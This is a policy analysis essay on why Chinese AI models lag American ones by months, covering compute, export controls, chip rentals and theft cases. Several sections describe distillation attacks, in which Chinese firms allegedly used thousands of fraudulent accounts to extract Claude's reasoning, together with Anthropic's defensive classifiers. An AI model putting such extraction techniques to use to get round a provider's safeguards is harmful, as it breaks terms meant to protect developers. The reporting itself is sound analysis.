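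Something like a temporary ceiling may help explain why the gap narrowed in 2024. The American frontier on the ECI hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, and American companies put some of their savings into cheaper models. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4 on almost every test at about a tenth of the price. Chinese developers benefited fully from the access effect while the performance effect was weak. The lag stopped shrinking when the frontier sped up again.

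R1 was only three ECI points behind o1. With equal methods, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would have put it about nine points behind. DeepSeek must have had a smaller disadvantage in compute than that, better methods than its rivals, or help from their models.

### How laboratories with less compute keep pace

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines what could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The essay's main point is that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

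A follower could pull ahead only by out-inventing the leader. DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO show that a company with less compute can produce important methods, and scarcity may encourage it to take risks. But testing new ideas requires large experiments, and American laboratories can afford more of them. They also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. The richer laboratories will therefore probably invent faster, if anything.

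A follower can also reproduce the leader's inventions from public information. Within seven months of DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, a small academic team built a similar one, before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models spread in much the same way.

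According to the essay, reproducing existing methods probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of the compute. A new training run might take three months, during which the leader improves further, and the richer laboratories can copy open Chinese methods just as easily. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have less reason to run so many experiments if they could adopt finished methods, whether published or stolen.

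The author finds distillation the most convincing explanation, because it helps whoever has the weaker model. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the saving in pre-training compute needed to reach a given score was at least hundreds-fold on a mathematics test, but only several-fold on graduate-level science. The essay's few examples measure different things and only weakly suggest a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills. In the formula above, a threefold saving for the follower alone would cut the lag from about nine months to four and a half.

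Distillation has limits even when nobody tries to stop it. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in general use, and a company that wants broad reasoning ability probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning. The essay concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap considerably but probably doesn't close it.

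Much depends on whether the compute gap really was tenfold. The essay's comparison of total chips covers MiniMax and Zhipu, not DeepSeek or Alibaba. In January 2025, Amodei thought DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies, based on an unconfirmed report that it had 50,000. With equal methods and sixfold progress, that disadvantage would mean a lag of only about three or four months, roughly what the ECI shows for R1. For training compute, Epoch AI puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, but calls the o1 figure speculative. If it is right, DeepSeek had a much larger disadvantage, and its own inventions or other companies' outputs must have contributed more.

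## Evidence of copied outputs and stolen secrets

If DeepSeek trained R1 with only a tenth of o1's compute, training on American models' answers may have helped. DeepSeek could have picked up those answers by accident from the web or collected them on purpose. Somebody could also have stolen documents, code or weights. There is good evidence of accidental copying before 2025 and of deliberate copying in 2026. The evidence of deliberate copying in 2024 and 2025 is much weaker, and no public evidence connects a theft to a Chinese frontier model.

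### AI-written text on the web

By 2024 people had posted many chatbot answers online, and any company that trains on web pages will collect some of them. DeepSeek admits that this happened with V3. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company's supplement to the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, where DeepSeek states that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the last part of pre-training.

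The training text for DeepSeek's V3 ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The text could have included worked answers from GPT-4, but not o1's chains of thought. Accidental copying might therefore explain part of V3's general ability, but it can't explain how DeepSeek learned to train a reasoning model.

Chinese and American developers both train on web text that includes answers from OpenAI's models, but these answers probably help followers more, since a leader has little to learn from its own older models. Better security at OpenAI could not have kept the answers off the web, because its customers published them.

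Outsiders can't check whether the copying was accidental. The Stanford assessors gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquires data, and noted that its account doesn't fully explain where it got the data it used to turn V3 into R1.

### The charges of unauthorised distillation

OpenAI's suspicions about R1 became public within days of the model's release in January 2025. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the reasoning that o1 hides from its users. If true, this would be more serious than collecting ordinary answers, because a rival would most want to imitate the hidden reasoning.

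DeepSeek answered that September. According to Scientific American, its researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". As reported, though, the rebuttal does not address whether DeepSeek used other kinds of answers from OpenAI's models, or any answers from other companies' models.

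The next accusations came in February 2026, when OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. TechInformed dates the memo to 12 February. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* says the memo alleges that Chinese firms extracted extensive data from ChatGPT, but the article gives no volumes or dates.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted programming and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek collected reasoning, had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and asked it for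 politically safe replies to questions that China censors.

By late June, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic wrote to two senators about 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026. The figure was much higher by September, when Anthropic published its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) puts it at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Either Alibaba's use grew very quickly after the letter, or Anthropic later linked more traffic to Alibaba.

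The September report named seven Chinese developers. Besides Alibaba, it attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, 3.4 million to Zhipu, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of the exchanges did more than supply training data. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in ten days. It says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and to research model design, uses that go beyond distillation.

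On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying the outputs of American models. MeriTalk reports that the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens over millions of interactions since "at least late 2024", and that the targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

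The Chinese government rejects such charges. Its embassy in Washington objected in February to the "politicisation" of technology and to American export controls, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Mass Data Harvesting*. When a White House memo repeated the accusations in April, the embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Neither reply addressed Anthropic's specific numbers.

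### How far to trust the accusers

Anthropic has several reasons to make these charges. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. In its February post, it complained that people wrongly treat Chinese progress as a sign that the controls don't work, and argued that the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave investors reason to ask how secure its lead was. DeepSeek and Alibaba have an interest in denying the charges.

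Anthropic says it matched account data to particular companies with high confidence, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution. American agencies support it, but they may have relied partly on reports from the companies making the accusations.

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found descriptions of distillation from leading models, including without permission, which Cheung considers essential to the rise of Chinese AI. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, also said the evidence that Chinese companies do this is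 strong.

The general charge is therefore probably true. But it mostly concerns the wrong years for explaining how the gap first narrowed.

| Charge | Accused | Period of the alleged copying | Could it have affected models of 2024 and 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Before R1's release | Yes, R1 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Chinese firms, including DeepSeek | Not given in press accounts | Unclear |
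| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not given | Possibly late models of 2025 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | No |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Seven developers | December 2025 to August 2026 | No, except perhaps a model released that December |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six developers | Since at least late 2024 | Yes, from R1 onwards, and perhaps the last stage of V3 |

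Only OpenAI's first charge clearly concerns one of the models that closed the gap. The lag shrank most between May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2, and January 2025, so "late 2024" covers only the end of that period. V2 came out too early for any of the dated charges to explain it.

Copying could have started earlier without anyone recording it. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers worried in 2022 and 2023 about whether they were allowed to train on the outputs of commercial models, so the idea was already common. American companies may not have been looking for Chinese distillation then.

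### How much distillation helps

The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 equal about 19% of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 750 million tokens, or about 0.005% of the text used to train V3. The comparison with fine-tuning data is more relevant, because developers mainly use distilled answers in fine-tuning, where a small amount of good data can change a model a great deal. Neither comparison shows that the exchanges were used to train R1 or V3, and Lambert guessed that they contributed to V4.

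Lambert thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect even there and were probably a small team's experiment. He took the other two companies, MiniMax and Moonshot, more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for his institute's Olmo 3 model had about 20 billion, so the two companies had enough to improve a model noticeably.

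His verdict on DeepSeek does not apply to the later figures. The 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July were about 80 times the February total. At 5,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 755 billion tokens, or 2% of the text used to train Qwen3. That is a lot of fine-tuning data, though a company would probably discard much of it.

People disagree about what a developer can learn from all this text. When a company distils its own model, it can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the tokens the model chose, so each answer carries less information. Lambert adds that training on a stronger model's answers can make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Using those answers to build a better model is itself a research problem.

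The case that copying outputs has a large effect starts with the amount of compute reinforcement learning requires. American companies now spend more than half their compute on it and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. A model makes many failed attempts before it finds useful ways of reasoning, and a rival can then train on the successful answers without spending compute on the failures. In one study the article cites, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 answers from DeepSeek's best model.

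Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates in the same article that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the current gap at three to six months, so it would grow to nearly six to twelve. The estimate is plausible as arithmetic. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, losing it would double the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. But it is uncertain whether distillation saves that much for a large, general model.

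Beren Millidge, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, thinks people overstate the importance of distillation. He argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a start in solving problems, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. He thinks a company without access to American models' outputs could filter its own model's answers or pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies pay experts at home, and that this would cost more but still work. His main evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason without any examples to copy.

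Lambert agrees that reinforcement learning limits what a rival can copy. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says distillation helps most when a developer enters a new area, such as advanced physics, and needs some good examples to start with, but much work remains after that. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a weaker one, perhaps one that anyone may legally distil, can give better results.

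The argument is harder to apply to 2024 and 2025. If distillation matters less now because reinforcement learning has grown, it mattered more before, as Lambert says. The models of 2024 got more of their ability from fine-tuning, so a modest amount of copied text could have helped them more than it would help a model today.

R1 is partly an exception. Reinforcement learning had already given R1-Zero nearly all of R1's ability in mathematics, so copied reasoning could have added only a few points to R1's scores in mathematics. It might have made a larger difference to R1's writing, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

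Timing also matters in claims that a particular model came from distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of trying to extract capabilities from Claude Fable. Some commentators tied this to Kimi K3, but Fable 5 was only weeks old when Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks Fable probably had no influence on K3 as a teacher. Fable could still influence the next Kimi model.

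Some of the best evidence that distillation matters comes from ByteDance. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the Chinese company would not distil rival models, the Hindustan Times reports. He acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, but thought companies that relied on distillation could never really overtake the frontier. The remark gives ByteDance a flattering excuse for weaker models, but Zhang had nothing to gain from American restrictions and still believed that distillation helped his rivals.

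Before the September figures, Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. That seems about right for 2024 and 2025. Khan's higher estimate needn't contradict her. Even if the gap doubled, Chinese developers would be no more than about a year behind, so something else keeps them from being several years behind.

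That assumes Chinese developers could fall back on their own work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the gains accumulate, because each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil permanently improves the models they build on. If they had done no distillation since 2024, the gap might therefore be wider than the one that would open if they stopped now, though nobody has measured the difference.

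### Models that resemble each other

Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and some occasionally call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, according to the Hindustan Times. This is better evidence that text from American models entered their training than of how it got there. A model could learn the name ChatGPT from web pages that DeepSeek collected by accident, or from another model trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

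Lambert thinks a model that calls itself Claude probably learned to do so in fine-tuning, from answers that included Claude's reasoning. Fine-tuning teaches a model to repeat phrases that are common in its examples, so he sees the use of Claude's name as a sign of distillation. The evidence would be stronger if the phrase the model uses to identify itself as Claude was rare on the web when the developer collected its data, or if the model also reproduced a rival model's unusual mistakes.

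General similarity between models is harder to interpret, because two developers that train on the same web pages, use the same published methods and aim at the same tests will end up with models that are alike in some ways. Similarity also can't show how much copied text improved a model. A few thousand examples might change its style without improving its mathematics.

### The dispute over whether distillation is theft

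American officials mostly describe unauthorised distillation as theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers the White House memo of April 2026, in which Kratsios complained that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Supporters of this view reasonably argue that a rival that distils a model takes something valuable, even though the original model is still there. The developer spends heavily to build a capability, and the rival obtains it under false pretences and against the developer's terms, then competes with the developer.

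Toner notes that if a rival uses distillation to recreate a company's training data, a court might treat this as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. That would be the same kind of legal wrong as taking the data from a server.

The case against calling distillation theft is that the buyer received only what the seller sold. Toner describes distillation as a breach of terms of service, a contractual violation, and stresses that it can't steal a model wholesale. The seller keeps the weights, code and unpublished methods secret. Osmonbekov points out that American export controls don't cover the practice, and Lambert says nobody took action against the smaller developers who had long done the same thing.

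Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The payment came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Financial Express' *Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft* reports that, after Anthropic's February allegations, Elon Musk accused it of "stealing training data at a massive scale". Musk runs a competing AI company, and seven months later the American agencies listed his company's Grok models among the targets of Chinese distillation.

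The Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think distillation is morally wrong, because the American companies built their own models on text they took from the internet for free. This is a fair point about the companies' moral standing, but it doesn't make distillation harmless, since Alibaba could have wronged Anthropic even if Anthropic could have wronged authors first.

Calling both copied outputs and stolen secrets "theft" hides a practical difference that matters more than the word in explaining how leads erode. A laboratory that protected its secrets perfectly could still lose part of its lead if competitors copied the answers it sells.

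### Stolen documents and code

Two known cases involve material taken from leading American AI companies before DeepSeek released V3. Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. This is the kind of algorithmic secret that Aschenbrenner worried about. But nobody has publicly linked the intruder to a Chinese developer, and the July 2024 *New York Times* report that Toner cites presented the case as raising fears that China could do the same.

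The other case has a clear Chinese connection, but the stolen information is less relevant. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. Ding had taken large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI.

Chip designs would have done little to help DeepSeek build V3, which it trained on Nvidia's chips. Toner says chip-design secrets are of limited use without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Some of Google's know-how about running large clusters might have helped a Chinese laboratory, but there is no public sign that it reached DeepSeek or Alibaba.

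A third theft, in April 2026, came too late to affect the gap in 2024 and 2025. Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of it could help train advanced models. The case shows that suppliers hold some of a laboratory's most useful secrets, and the laboratory's own security staff can't protect them there.

These cases show that people steal valuable AI secrets, but not that theft brought Chinese models closer to the frontier in 2024 or 2025.

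### Stolen weights and the value of silence

There is no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. Toner calls weights the "crown jewels" of the leading companies, but every theft she describes involves something else. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so copying it out of a company unnoticed is difficult, though she thinks it is possible.

DeepSeek's V3 is very unlikely to be an American model under another name, because weights work only with the structure they were trained for, and DeepSeek had already published most of V3's structure. However, a thief could run a stolen model in private and train a new one on its answers. The victim would find none of its own weights in the new model.

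The absence of a known case is worth only as much as the chance that a theft would have come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the silence, that an important theft took place. Let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard of it by now. After hearing nothing, the probability of a theft should be

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a theft helped one of these models. Two years without a public report of one would lower that estimate to about 18% if a tenth of such thefts become public in that time, about 11% if half do, and below 5% if four-fifths do.

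There are reasons to think *d* is low. An intelligence service tries hard to hide its work, and it can pass on what it learns without telling the recipient where it came from. The victim may never notice, or may keep quiet to protect its reputation or a planned share sale. Investigators may also keep the case secret to protect their sources. Toner cites a 2024 RAND analysis that found many areas where frontier AI companies could improve their security immediately, which suggests they might also have missed intrusions.

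There are also reasons to think that a theft that helped the Chinese companies would have become public by now. American companies have been eager to accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, and the American government was making its own accusations, so both would have had a motive to reveal a theft that explained those rivals' success. The public learned of both the OpenAI intrusion and Ding's case by 2024, within about two years of the events. Any theft that helped V3 or R1 happened before February 2025, so by October 2026 it had stayed out of public view for at least 20 months. But the cases that became public are a poor guide to how long others stay hidden.

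The lack of a known theft is stronger evidence that Chinese developers didn't steal weights than that they didn't steal methods. Stealing weights means moving a huge file, and the developer would have to invent a plausible history for any model it made with them. Someone can pass on a method in a conversation, so the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that no methods were stolen. The published papers and test runs behind V3 and R1 are a better reason to believe that DeepSeek could have built those models without stolen methods.

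## What restrictions on chips and model access changed

Restrictions offer another way to find out what Chinese developers depended on. If the US government or an American company cuts off something they use and their lag behind American models then grows, they probably needed it. If the lag stays the same, either they could manage without it or they found a way around the restriction. The US government has limited chip sales to China since October 2022. In autumn 2026 it also restricted renting chips abroad, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation.

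### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule restricted only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, as Nvidia's H100 did. For the H800, Nvidia cut the connection speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600, and could therefore sell it to China without a licence.

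The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. The National Law Review (2023) reported that the new rule took effect on 16 November. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s for several months before that and keep using them afterwards.

DeepSeek acknowledged in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper that, besides its H800s, it owned A100s, older Nvidia chips that it used for preparatory experiments. Its parent, High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rule restricted them.

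The size of DeepSeek's total chip stock is disputed. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had about 60,000 chips: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Only the H100s would have been illegal to sell to China throughout, and DeepSeek has not confirmed having any. Amodei thought that some of DeepSeek's chips were very probably smuggled. Smuggling isn't needed to explain V3's final training run, which used only 2,048 H800s, though extra chips would have helped with the experiments beforehand.

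DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year and compute grows fourfold, the lag formula in the section on training costs converts a fourfold disadvantage into a lag of about five months. Liang had some reason to stress the chip shortage, since it made his company's results look more impressive, but he was also admitting that Chinese methods were behind.

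### Smuggled and rented chips

Most of the public evidence of smuggling concerns the period after V3 and R1. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips into China. B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

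Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States doesn't allow exports of those chips to China, but even if DePue is right, the companies could have rented them in another country instead of smuggling them.

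Renting chips abroad was easier for Chinese companies than smuggling them and, until recently, seemed to be legal. The 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly stop a data centre in Malaysia from selling a Chinese company time on its chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

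The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. Until late 2026, then, the controls restricted which chips Chinese companies could own far more than which they could use.

### V3 and R1 as a test of the controls

DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that the 2022 rule allowed, so its success is mainly evidence of a hole in that rule, not of the controls failing. The government had closed the hole a year before V3 came out. A ban on new purchases also takes time to have an effect, because chips last for years and the follower keeps its old ones while the leader's stock grows. And because training keeps getting cheaper, controls on chips can only delay a follower. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 ran on only 512 chips, and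 no export rule could realistically keep that many from a large company.

But V3 and R1 don't show that the controls worked either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the score gap on Epoch AI's chart at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and three in January 2025. The chip controls were in force the whole time, but the lull at the American frontier after GPT-4 is a more likely reason the gap narrowed. Timing alone would suggest that the controls helped Chinese developers catch up, which is hard to believe.

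The delay caused by the H800's slow connections is one of the few effects of the controls that outsiders can estimate. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. If it could otherwise have used them for computing, it lost about 15% of its compute, which by the same formula adds less than three weeks to the lag. Having fewer chips probably delayed DeepSeek more, but estimating that delay would require knowing how many chips it would have bought without the controls, and Liang's remarks suggest only that it wanted more.

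### The rental rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Data centres anywhere in the world now need American permission to supply companies headquartered in China with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

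The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, equates this to roughly 750 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had almost three times as much computing power. On 750 chips, the main run would have taken about five months instead of 54 days. The 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning would have been under the limit.

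Splitting a large run among several data centres would not necessarily avoid the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies to linked centres that share a workload and that the rule can cover chips already installed.

The supply of rented chips probably won't stop all at once. Operators that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau will consider requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it this kind of authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. That could give companies grounds to challenge the rule in court.

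### The defences against distillation

Anthropic had acted some weeks earlier. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, reported early evidence that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less text from Claude's chains of thought. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling such text the most valuable kind of data for training a rival.

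Anthropic made it harder to move this reasoning between accounts and models. For example, developer accounts opened since 31 August cannot edit certain parts of earlier exchanges with its newest models. The company also uses two classifiers that detect attempts to extract reasoning, and says they wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

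The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7% of its revenue as a result. Accepting that loss would suggest that the company takes distillation seriously, but Anthropic also benefits if investors and officials believe it can stop the practice. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured the 90 to 99% reduction in attacks itself, on its own platform, without an independent audit. That figure doesn't measure how much distillers now collect elsewhere.

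The remaining data could still be useful. If the number of exchanges fell by the same percentage, the 151 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would become 1.5 to 15 million, more than the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Chinese developers also have whatever they collected earlier, and Anthropic concedes that the new measures may not work for long.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

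Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said Zhipu missed that date partly because of better defences against distillation, and that the rental rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did release GLM-5.4 that month, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

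Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Reuters but attributes Zhipu's delay to reduced access to chips. Reduced access is less likely to be the main cause so far, because the rule was only a week old when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, and existing operators still had almost three months to apply for permission. But some data centres may have cut back early, because Nvidia had told operators earlier in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

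Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent chips abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. According to Reuters, the company expects the usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly responded by looking for chips to rent in Europe.

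A source told Reuters that Moonshot has also found it harder to collect data from Anthropic and OpenAI, and has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, the crackdown has made distillation less convenient but has not ended it. Moonshot has publicly denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

These reports are the most direct evidence that restrictions slow Chinese developers, but they come from a few unnamed people. Large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and American restrictions are a convenient excuse for delays. A delay also doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

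### Measurements from the end of 2026

Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months if the crackdown on distillation slows Chinese developers further. In September, Mozilla estimated the gap for open-weight models at three to six months. Tom's Hardware doesn't say who made the nine-month projection, but it falls in the middle of the range implied by Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation.

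A nine-month lag would not be unusual either, since before these restrictions Epoch AI and CAISI had both estimated lags of up to about eight months.

The same article reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That gap is close to Epoch's long-run average. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, too early for the autumn restrictions to have affected it.

Around the end of November, the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap therefore can't be compared with gaps from before the change.

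American models had also improved. Kimi K3 fell from third on the index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The drop came two months before the rental rule.

A model on sale in early December 2026 provides almost no evidence about the rental rule, because its developer must have done nearly all the training before the rule took effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation should have an effect sooner, because they hinder the later training that improves an existing model. Limits on computing should matter more for the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

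### Why the two restrictions are hard to separate

In the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute and a threefold saving from distillation lags by about four and a half months. The lag grows to 9.8 months if the developer can no longer distil and also loses a quarter of its compute, or if it can still distil but loses three-quarters of its compute. Anyone who saw only the longer lag could not tell which had happened.

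The restrictions also affect each other. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes distillation as a way to make up for scarce chips. A company that loses chips therefore has more reason to distil. But Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, in which case the rental rule would limit distillation as well as access to chips.

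American policy is also mixed. Conditions published in the Federal Register allow licensed sales of some advanced chips to China, up to half the quantity of the same product shipped for use in the United States. These sales could replace some of the rented chips.

### What to look for in 2027

The best test is whether Chinese models fall below their own earlier trend, because a longer lag could mean only that American companies sped up. On scaling01's trend line from before the autumn restrictions, Chinese models should reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, or by mid-June at the slow end of the range. If none has reached that level by autumn 2027, Chinese progress will have slowed in absolute terms.

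Differences between companies could help identify the cause. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. ByteDance says it does not distil rival models.

| Result in 2027 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Moonshot and Alibaba fall below trend, but DeepSeek and Zhipu do not | They depended on rented chips |
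| Companies accused of distillation fall below trend, but ByteDance does not | They depended on American models' outputs |
| All of them fall below trend | The restrictions together, or some other problem in China |
| All of them stay on trend, but the lag grows | American developers sped up |
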